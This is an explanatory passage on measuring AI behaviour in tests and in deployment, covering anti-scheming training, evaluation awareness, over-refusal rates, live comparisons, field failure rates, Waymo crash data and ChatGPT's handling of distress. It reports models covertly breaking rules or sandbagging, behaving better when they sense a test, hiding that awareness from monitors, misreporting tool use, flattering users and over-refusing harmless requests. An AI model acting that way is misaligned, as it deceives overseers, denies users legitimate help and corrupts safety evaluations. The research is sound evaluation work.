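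In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied whether training could reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles that forbid such actions. They used 26 evaluations unlike the training material to compare each model before and after the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

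The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, so the researchers checked whether this affected what the models did. They found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested and more when they were unaware. They concluded that awareness could account for part of the improvement. How large a part is unknown, so the thirtyfold reduction in those tests should not be read as an estimate for ordinary use.

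The check relied on what the models wrote, and later work has looked for awareness that a model doesn't express. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that separates tests from ordinary conversations, and then push the model along it:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

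A positive α strengthens the model's representation of being tested, and a negative α weakens it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* applies this technique to six open models, contrasting real user conversations with benchmarks of honesty and truthfulness. Benchmark questions are also tidier than real messages, so the direction might partly represent tidiness.

Such a check changed the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the model scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it had recognised them as tests. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of work by Nanda's team, reports that the rate rose to 8% when researchers suppressed this recognition. Changing a model's activations can also make it misbehave simply by disrupting it, so a careful experiment adds random changes of the same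 size as a control.

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 provides the strongest evidence from 2026 that written reasoning is not enough. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the original information. With this tool, the researchers found cases in which Opus 4.6 internally treated a situation as a test without saying so. They confirmed their findings with other methods because the training does not reward descriptions for being true.

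Reading a model's written reasoning may become an even weaker check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The bias can make a model look either better or worse than it is in normal use. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models (2026)* summarises one study in which models tended to hide unsafe behaviour during evaluations, and another in which they were more deceptive with benchmark-style prompts than in natural conversations. A developer therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

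### Tests built from real conversations

A partial remedy is to build the test from real conversations. A developer samples logged conversations, removes personal details and cuts each one off before one of the assistant's answers. The old and new versions each write that answer, and the same graders score both sets. Because real people wrote the messages, the model is less likely to detect that it is being tested, and the questions resemble those that users ask.

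In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI reported deception in 4.8% of o3's answers and 2.1% of answers from GPT-5 with reasoning, on a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic. These figures are better evidence about ordinary use than results from a staged dilemma would be, but they don't show what caused the difference, because the two models differ in many ways.

Real conversations can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes how GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Models were also much less likely to mention being tested in these production evaluations than in conventional ones.

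The method works best for testing a single answer. If version B asks a customer for an order number and version A did not, the log contains no reply to B's question. Someone would have to invent one, which would make the conversation partly artificial again. Actions are also hard to replay, because the retailer can't issue last month's refunds a second time. It must simulate the payment system instead, and a model might detect the simulation. The logs contain few examples of rare dangers, so developers still need staged attacks. Some users may also object to a company reusing their conversations, even with names removed.

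Another approach is to make staged tests more realistic. Anthropic took this approach in January 2026 with version 2.0 of Petri, its automated auditing tool, which simulates whole conversations with a model.

### Fewer harmful answers, more refusals

*SSP-Bench (2026)* also found the link that Desai and colleagues saw between refusal and over-refusal. Across models, safety scores had a correlation of 0.84 with refusals of harmless questions that sound risky. Such refusals were most common on hate and discrimination (16.3% on average) and sensitive historical or political topics (13.3%), and much rarer on illegal activities (3.3%). An organisation whose users ask about history could therefore see more harmless questions refused than one whose users ask about tax law, even if both use the same model.

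Developers measure the cost with an over-refusal rate:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused / harmless requests tested

*Dialectics of Alignment (2026)* reports that this rate rose from 1.33% to 1.86% after a safety modification to a small model, or from about 12 refusals to 17 on the same 913 prompts. Even if the modified model refused the same 12 prompts and five more, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06, so the rise could be due to chance. However, the data don't rule out side effects from the modification.

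The rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. *Dialectics of Alignment* uses a program that flags any answer whose opening resembles a stock refusal, whatever follows. *SafeSearch (2025)* used another AI model as the judge and found that it labelled some helpful answers as refusals, including one that declined part of a request and then suggested safe alternatives. *Beyond Over-Refusal (2025)* deals with this by separating full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Of its 580 prompts, 340 are safe and 240 are unsafe. Researchers made some of the unsafe prompts by removing whatever had made a safe prompt safe. A model that reacts only to alarming words will do badly on either the safe prompts or the unsafe ones.

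Small differences in wording may also change whether a model refuses. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals? (2025)* points out that most benchmarks can't detect this because they test each prompt separately, so it tests groups of paraphrases with the same intent. Tests of agents must also account for correct refusals. *BLINDSPOT (2026)* distinguishes unnecessary refusals from those that a policy or a missing approval justifies. For example, the retailer's assistant should refuse to pay a $60 refund on its own because its limit is $50.

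The retailer could report both rates together, with the number of cases behind each:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 20 of 200 (10%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Harmless but risky-sounding requests refused | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |

The practical effect depends on how common the two kinds of request are. If the assistant receives 50 harmful and 1,000 risky-sounding but harmless requests a week, B gives three fewer harmful answers and refuses 50 more harmless requests. That is about 17 extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented, which may be worthwhile if the harmful answers reveal home addresses but not if they are merely rude.

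The table doesn't yet show that B is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. To test this, the retailer could give version A stricter instructions until it also refuses 7% of the harmless requests. If A then answers only 4% of the harmful ones, stricter instructions work as well as B's new training. If A still answers 8%, B is better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

*SafeSearch* describes a training method that limits this side effect by rewarding a search agent for being helpful as well as safe. The agent refused fewer than 15% of 300 harmless prompts, while an otherwise similar agent trained without the helpfulness reward refused more than twice as many.

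### Randomised comparison among live users

To find out how customers respond to a new version, which none of these tests can show, the retailer can run a randomised live comparison, often called an A/B test. It randomly assigns each customer to version A or version B during the same four weeks, so holidays, new products and the decision to send billing disputes to staff affect both groups alike.

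When the retailer switched everyone to B, complaints fell from 30 to 24 per 1,000 conversations. Suppose it had instead split its 40,000 conversations evenly, and complaints had been 25 per 1,000 with A and 24 with B. The estimated reduction from the update would be one complaint per 1,000, with a confidence interval from about −2 to 4. Most of the fall would have happened without the update, probably because of the change to billing disputes.

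The retailer should assign customers rather than conversations to each version, because someone who meets both may complain about one because of the other. The analysis then has to allow for several conversations coming from the same customer. The retailer should also fix the length of the comparison beforehand, since a team that checks every day and stops at the first significant result will often stop on one that is due to chance. Random assignment can't fully separate the groups if they share resources such as staff. If B passes more conversations to staff, customers using A may wait longer for help, which would make B look better.

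Live comparisons expose real people to any faults in the new version, so developers usually run them after laboratory tests and begin with a small share of users. This reveals common problems quickly, but it doesn't provide enough conversations to rule out rare, serious ones.

A soundly randomised experiment can still make a harmful change look like an improvement if it measures the wrong outcome. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave some users of Microsoft's search engine Bing very poor results. Those users had to search again and clicked on more advertisements, so searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%.

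Users' immediate approval of a chatbot is easy to measure, but it can reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A live comparison that counted only ratings and return visits would have chosen the flattering model. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had done well with users in such a comparison but was too flattering.

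The retailer's customers would probably give high marks to an assistant that grants every refund or promises a delivery date it has no data to support. So the retailer could also count repeat contacts, broken promises and refunds that staff later reverse. Some of these appear only after weeks, so the retailer could keep a small, randomly chosen group on version A for another three months.

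## Failure rates observed in use

When the last customers move to version B, the retailer loses its comparison group and has to rely on field data, such as conversation logs, reversed refunds and staff scores for a sample of chats. Only field data can show how the assistant performs with real customers month after month. But customers, products and record-keeping also change during those months, and any of these changes can affect the failure rate.

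Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed this work for CAISI in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers, and sorted the material into six kinds of monitoring. The right-hand column adds examples for the retailer.

| Kind of monitoring | Question | What the retailer might track |
|---|---|---|
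| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of sampled chats that follow the refund policy |
| Operational | Does it provide consistent service? | Outages and response times |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output good? | How often customers misunderstand a refusal |
| Security | Does it withstand attacks and misuse? | Fraudulent refunds |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Personal data kept past the legal limit |
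| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Hard for one retailer to measure |

Organisations lack trusted guidelines on methods, and their logs are often scattered across many systems. Correct answers to compare outputs with ("ground truth") arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had recorded a baseline and how large a deviation should trigger a review. They also had trouble detecting drift. Reading logs can invade users' privacy, and companies have little incentive to publish what they find. Rao and colleagues grouped comments by theme, so their report shows what worries practitioners but not how common each problem is. The report doesn't set out a procedure, but epidemiologists and road-safety researchers have a well-tried one, and most of it applies to AI.

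### From failures to a rate

The team first defines what counts as a failure, precisely enough that two people reading the same log would count the same failures. Even a definition that sounds objective can mislead. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined crash reports that operators of automated vehicles must file with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Tow trucks removed only the automated vehicle in 791 crashes, and the other party's vehicle in 159. Operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage, so using tows to identify serious crashes partly measures the operators' recovery policy.

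A failure rate also requires a measure of exposure, the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. Without it, a growing service will usually seem to get worse. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the monthly count of self-driving incidents rose very slightly over time while incidents per million miles fell, although neither trend was distinguishable from chance. That rate was also flawed, because the incidents came from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California. Incident databases and user complaints often have no matching exposure figure.

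The choice of unit also affects the failure rate. Suppose the assistant makes 20 serious errors in 10,000 conversations, and an update then makes it end conversations too early, so that customers need two to settle each problem. The same 20 errors now occur in 20,000 conversations. The rate per conversation has halved, but the rate per customer hasn't changed and the service is less convenient.

Most organisations cannot read every conversation, so they have to sample, which makes rare failures hard to count. For example, a supplier might provide the retailer's assistant to many shops, which together have one million conversations a quarter. An automatic filter flags 1,000 of them, and staff confirm 30 serious failures. To see what the filter missed, staff read 10,000 of the other conversations at random and find one more failure. Scaled up to all the unflagged conversations, this suggests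 about 100 missed failures, with a 95% interval from roughly 3 to 560. The recorded rate is 30 failures per million conversations, but the true rate could be several times higher. Switching to a more sensitive filter would also raise the recorded rate, just as changing the judge can shift a test score.

Labels can also carry the bias of whoever wrote the record. Jang had a language model classify the crashes from the operators' written accounts. In 26 cases the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model agreed in only seven of them. The retailer's labels also arrive late, because staff learn whether a promised delivery date was right only after it has passed. The most recent week will always look better than it was unless they wait before calculating its failure rate.

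### Comparing two periods

Suppose the supplier keeps its filter and definitions fixed, and confirmed serious failures fall from 30 to 18 per million conversations after an update. The rate ratio is the new rate divided by the old one, here 0.60, which means a 40% fall. If a and b are the numbers of failures in the two periods, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio comes from

ln(rate ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)

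The interval depends on the number of failures, so the same rates can be weak or strong evidence:

| Conversations in each period | Failures before | Failures after | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.33 to 1.08 |
| 10 million | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.72 |

With one million conversations in each period, the data are compatible with either a fall of two-thirds or a rise of 8%. With ten million, the rate has clearly fallen, by between 28% and 50%. At 10,000 conversations a week, the retailer would need almost two years to reach the first million, so it could hardly measure such rare failures without pooling data with other shops.

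As with grouped test questions, these intervals are too narrow if failures share a cause. If 12 of the first 30 failures came from one faulty price list, failures may have fallen only because nobody uploaded another. To show that the update caused the fall, the supplier would still need something like a randomised live comparison.

The mix of work may also have changed. Here is what could happen after the retailer starts sending most billing disputes straight to staff:

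| | Conversations before | Failure rate before | Conversations after | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 8,000 | 1.0% | 9,500 | 1.2% |
| Billing disputes | 2,000 | 6.0% | 500 | 7.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 2.0% | 10,000 | 1.5% |

The overall rate falls by a quarter although the assistant has got worse at both kinds of conversation. The retailer can adjust for this by applying the new rates to the old mix, which gives 0.8 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 7.0%, or about 2.4%. This method, called direct standardisation, corrects only for differences that the retailer has recorded. If customers have also begun to ask harder questions within each category, the adjusted rate will still mislead.

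### Watching for drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, setting or behaviour that alters its performance. Customers at the retailer might start asking about a new product, or managers might shorten the refund period, making an answer that was right in May wrong in June. The supplier might also change the model without announcing it.

Running the same stored test conversations every week can help narrow down the cause. If the scores fall, the assistant has changed. If they hold steady while the failure rate in real use rises, the customers, products or policies have probably changed.

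The retailer also needs a rule for when to investigate. If it normally has five failures a week, chance alone will produce either none or at least 11 in about 2% of weeks. An alarm set at 11 would therefore seldom go off by chance, but it would also be slow to detect a modest rise in failures. If the true average rose to seven a week, the alarm would have only a 10% chance of going off in any given week. Totalling failures over several weeks would make the change easier to detect. After twelve weeks at the higher rate, the retailer would expect about 84 failures instead of 60, which is more than three standard deviations above normal.

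A model's performance can depend heavily on where it is used. Epic, a US supplier of hospital software, sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic had reported that the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a study of about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan that put the figure at 63%, where guessing would give 50%. At the alert level they studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. The hospital had already switched the alerts off for a time in 2020, when Covid-19 changed its mix of patients and the model produced too many false alarms. In 2022 Epic reworked the model, changing the definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients'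 data before using it.

### Waymo's crashes and human drivers

Driverless taxis provide the most developed public example of failure rates in use, because miles are a natural measure of exposure and operators must report crashes. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, regularly publishes a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. The latest covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash of a given kind, regardless of fault.

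| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals in the table are based on the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages, and they treat the human rates as exact. For the worst outcome, Waymo's cars had about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo also lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of driving that far without a serious crash.

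*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed paper on Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. It describes how Waymo matches human crash data to its own driving. The human data come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same places, excluding freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't match by time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

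Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police, but makes no such correction for the other two outcomes. Without the correction, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction has a larger effect on the absolute difference, which would fall from 841 injury crashes to about 510 without it. In its September announcement, Waymo presented the difference of 841 crashes as "at least 841 people" who had avoided injury.

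*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found a similar percentage using a different method. It covered Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and removed crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. That left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The rate ratio was 0.32, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%.

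The two analyses find similar reductions in injury crashes but use different underlying rates. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 per million miles, less than half of Waymo's human benchmark. Their rate for Waymo's cars is also less than half of the company's figure (0.28 against 0.67). Each analysis uses the same method for Waymo's cars and human drivers, so the differences nearly cancel. Comparing Waymo's own crash rate with the human rate from Teoh and colleagues would give a reduction of only 55%.

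The human baseline is most uncertain in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Part of the gap comes from the correction for unreported crashes. Part probably also arises because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city itself. This may also be why IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists a reduction in police-reportable crashes of only 35% for San Francisco, compared with 76% for Phoenix. Across all four cities in the study, weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove changes the overall reduction only slightly, from 68% to 67%.

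*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) presents further objections from critics. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, argues that the comparison with human driving is unfair because Waymo's cars drive mostly on slow streets. Both analyses exclude human driving on freeways, which partly answers this objection, but some mismatch remains. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes but only 8% of the human ones happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is the right one for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace average driving, but a lenient one for judging whether they drive as well as a careful, sober person.

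Another objection is that empty cars have nobody inside to injure. Among the more serious crashes that Jang compared, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless vehicles with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in other ways, such as route and speed. Waymo's best reply is that crashes in which an airbag deploys are also down by 82%, since its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

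Waymo's cars have had too few fatal crashes to show whether their death rate is higher or lower than that of human drivers. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles would give Waymo a higher death rate than average American drivers, who have about one death per 80 million miles. At that rate, about 1.6 deaths would be expected over Waymo's mileage, but a count of two is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a seventh of the human rate to four and a half times it. The comparison also uses fatal crashes for Waymo and deaths for human drivers, and the two drove on different kinds of road. Waymo accepts that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths alone, and the engineer Phil Koopman estimates that it will need around two billion miles to do so.

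Waymo's employees wrote much of the research behind its benchmark, and Liu told Zipper that he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis. The IIHS study, which came out six months later, partly addresses that complaint, but it isn't fully independent of the company. Waymo supplied the mileage figures, the operators supplied the crash reports, and two of the study's authors had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. Anyone can download Waymo's crash list and mileage to check the arithmetic, but that wouldn't reveal a crash that the company had described too mildly. A legal duty to report doesn't rule this out. NHTSA reached a settlement with Cruise, a former rival, after Cruise failed to report fully on a crash in which its car had dragged a pedestrian.

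The yearly counts from Teoh and colleagues allow a rough test of whether Waymo's cars have improved, which these comparisons with human drivers do not show. Police-reportable crashes rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, but driverless miles rose from 9.1 million to 40 million, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. The rate ratio is 0.67, with an interval of 0.38 to 1.18. If the mix of cities had stayed the same as in 2023, the 2024 rate would have been about 1.08. The cars may well have become safer, but these counts are too small to establish it.

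Waymo's headline figures are even less suited to the purpose. The reduction in serious crashes went from 92% in Waymo's data through December 2025 to 94% in its June 2026 update and 95% in September. Each edition includes all the miles from the previous one, and the June update added Atlanta and airport service. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that methods can also change between editions. One more serious crash would have lowered the latest figure to 93%.

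Pooling data across software versions also hides differences between them. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after a major update, since a bad update could suddenly make the cars more dangerous. Waymo answers that splitting the data reduces statistical power, and that it tests each new version before release. Both are right, so the record of earlier versions provides little evidence about whether the newest one has a serious fault.

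Other robotaxi companies don't publish how many miles their vehicles drive, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Researchers can still compare the types of crashes. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across oncoming traffic made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers. These shares don't show how often vehicles crash, because they would stay the same if every type of crash became twice as frequent.

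### ChatGPT and sensitive conversations

People or models have to judge each answer to someone in distress against a definition of a bad answer, because no physical signal, such as an airbag deploying, marks the failure. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025 to respond better to signs of mental and emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported OpenAI's estimate, based on recent traffic, that answers falling short of its desired behaviour had become 65% to 80% less common.

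OpenAI defined the desired behaviour with help from more than 170 mental health experts. It also chose the conversations and ran the measurement. The experts' involvement makes the definition more credible, but when several of them judged whether the same answers met it, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

A relative reduction also doesn't show how many poor answers remain. If 10% of answers in such conversations fell short before the update, 2% to 3.5% would afterwards. If 50% fell short before, 10% to 17.5% would afterwards. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this is a very large number of people.

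OpenAI also ran tests on deliberately difficult conversations. The news site The Decoder gives the shares of answers that followed the company's rules, from which the fall in failures follows:

| Topic of the test | Followed the rules before | Followed the rules after | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional dependence | 50% | 97% | 94% |

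These results come from selected prompts, so the 27% doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled three-quarters of real conversations about psychosis. Outside experts also reviewed more than 1,800 answers and judged that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones than an older model, GPT-4o. All three sets of figures show an improvement, but they use different baselines, conversations and judges, so none confirms the size of the improvement in another.

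The estimate from traffic comes closest to a failure rate in use, but it depends on OpenAI's system for finding sensitive conversations. If that system misses people who express distress indirectly, the estimate leaves out the cases that ChatGPT is perhaps most likely to mishandle. The estimate also counts answers rather than what happened to the people who received them, so it would miss an answer that meets every rule but fails to help.

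In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or harm to others that become clear only over time. In the company's internal tests, answers in everyday chats were broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and users had no meaningful preference between them. These results are useful evidence about side effects. To show that ChatGPT now misses fewer people at risk, OpenAI would have to apply the same definition of risk to random samples of real conversations from before and after the change, including conversations that its detection system did not flag.

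## Reports from users, experts and affected people

The only way to learn what happened to people who read ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations is to ask them or wait for them to complain. This evidence depends on what people notice and choose to report, so it seldom gives a reliable rate, but each kind can reveal something that tests miss.

| Evidence | What it can find that tests miss | How it can mislead |
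|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Reasons and workarounds, such as customers giving up | The organisation talks to a few people, often the willing ones |
| Surveys | How common an experience is among users | Many people don't answer, or answer before they know the outcome |
| Expert review | Errors that customers can't recognise, such as a false statement about consumer law | Experts see the conversation but not its consequences |
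| Complaints | Harm that mattered enough for someone to write in | People who don't know they were misled don't complain |
| Override records | Cases in which staff knew something the system didn't | Staff may stop checking |
| Incident reports | Serious, unexpected events, including those at other organisations | Publicity and reporting rules affect the count |

### Turning words into counts

To compare complaints from one quarter to the next, an organisation has to sort them into categories, which researchers call coding. At the retailer, two members of staff could read 50 complaints together and write a codebook, a list of categories with definitions and borderline examples. They would then code a new batch separately, compare the results and revise the definitions before coding the rest. They should regularly reread the complaints coded as "other", because a new kind of failure will usually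 appear there first.

Suppose the two of them judge whether the assistant misled the customer in each of 200 complaints. Both say yes to 20 and no to 150. They disagree on the other 30, and each says yes to half of those. They therefore agree 85% of the time. But each says yes to 17.5% of the complaints, and two people who answered at random at that rate would agree on 0.175² + 0.825², or 71%. Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Bean and colleagues used for their review of benchmarks, allows for this:

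κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.85 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, which is only moderate agreement. If each of OpenAI's experts had rejected half of ChatGPT's answers, their agreement of 71% to 77% would mean a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54.

Raters can increase their agreement by talking to each other. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) coded a set of research papers for *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*. Three of them began with a quarter of the papers and had an average kappa of 0.62, which rose to 0.91 after about two months of discussion and recoding. The higher figure shows that they had settled on a shared reading, but another team with the same codebook might start nearer to 0.62. Discussion can also change what raters count, so the retailer's staff should code old and new complaints together, mixed and with the dates hidden,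 as with a new automated judge.

Some disagreement reflects real differences between people. If older customers find an answer patronising and younger ones don't, a majority vote could hide the problem for older customers.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Many surveys ask people whether they trust a system. Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system that may or may not justify it. Mehrotra and colleagues examined how researchers at AIES and FAccT, two AI ethics conferences, handle the difference. They found 241 papers from 2018 to 2025 that used the word "trustworthiness", and kept the 43 that contributed to understanding or measuring it.

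A review of 43 papers concluded that the field often conflates trust with trustworthiness. Some studies asked participants to rate their trust on a scale, and others counted how often participants gave the same answer as the AI. Both methods record what people think or do, not whether the system deserves their trust. A participant who always agrees with an AI that is right 70% of the time trusts it too much. Of the 43 papers, 34 gave no explicit verification or validation. Only three mentioned reliability, while 21 mentioned transparency. Papers from engineering conferences might show different results.

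In an experiment from one of the 43 papers, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions along with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, but they got more of the questions right. A company that removed such phrases might therefore see trust rise while its users made worse decisions.

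Satisfaction scores can mislead in the same way. Suppose 1,000 customers ask the retailer's assistant for a delivery date. Version A gives 900 dates, 18 of them wrong, and tells the other 100 customers that it doesn't know. Version B gives all 1,000 customers a date, and 58 are wrong. Satisfaction in a survey at the end of the chat rises from 82% to 88%, because customers prefer getting a date and can't yet know which dates are wrong. But the number of wrong dates has more than tripled. Surveying a random sample of the same customers again after the promised date would reveal the problem.

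### When staff overrule the system

When staff review a system's decisions, the override rate is the share they reverse. A falling rate may mean that the system has improved or that staff have become less careful.

| Out of 1,000 proposed refunds | Version A | Version B, six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong proposals that staff reverse | 60 | 30 |
| Correct proposals that staff reverse | 20 | 10 |
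| Override rate | 8% | 4% |
| Wrong refunds that go through | 20 | 50 |

In this example, the override rate halves even though the assistant has not improved, and more wrong refunds go through. The retailer could find out which explanation is right by having a second person judge a random sample of proposals without knowing what the first person decided.

Overrides can also show where a system is weak, so developers who treat every override as a human error may try to eliminate useful corrections. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score from a predictive model. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Hao-Fei Cheng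 and colleagues (2022) compared four years of staff decisions with what the model alone would have decided. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases were sent for investigation would have been 20% under the model alone, but was 9% under the staff's decisions.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST combined people's reports with scripted tests in a pilot called ARIA 0.1. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks. Each application had to discuss a TV series without giving away the plot (TV Spoilers), respect dietary needs (Meal Planner) or give correct travel information (Pathfinder). The tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious ones. For example, a spoiler stood for private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

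In model testing, an engineer ran a fixed script. In red teaming, people tried to make an application break its rules by getting it to reveal something prohibited or withhold something permitted. In field testing, people chose their own questions and continued until they had what they needed. A NIST official said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects nobody knew about.

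NIST (2025) reports that seven annotators judged 508 conversations and that the human testers filled in questionnaires. Field testers rated how accurate, complete and satisfying the information was. They also said whether they trusted the application, but that answer did not count towards the published scores.

NIST combined the judgements in its Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, describe as a "measurement tree". NIST converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, on which a higher number means more risk. It then summarises the answers to each question, the questions within each group, and finally the annotators' and testers' scores, mostly by averaging. The overall score is the highest of the results from the three kinds of test. NIST published example scores for the risk that an application is not valid and reliable:

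| | Application A: Pathfinder | Application B: TV Spoilers | Application C: Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall (highest test) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

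NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each application had a different task. The scores also have no margins of error, although they are based on only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Greenberg and colleagues therefore use the scores to describe the applications, not to rank them.

Application C did badly in the scripted test, but the people who used it were fairly content. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may struggle with scripted prompts, or the script may not resemble real use. The published scores are evidence against the first. On the five questions that annotators answered for both tests, their scores average 6.30 for the script and 2.84 for the field conversations, which is close to the users' own 2.03. Most of the gap therefore comes from the test rather than from who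 judged it. The script was also short and odd, with eight prompts, including one that asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

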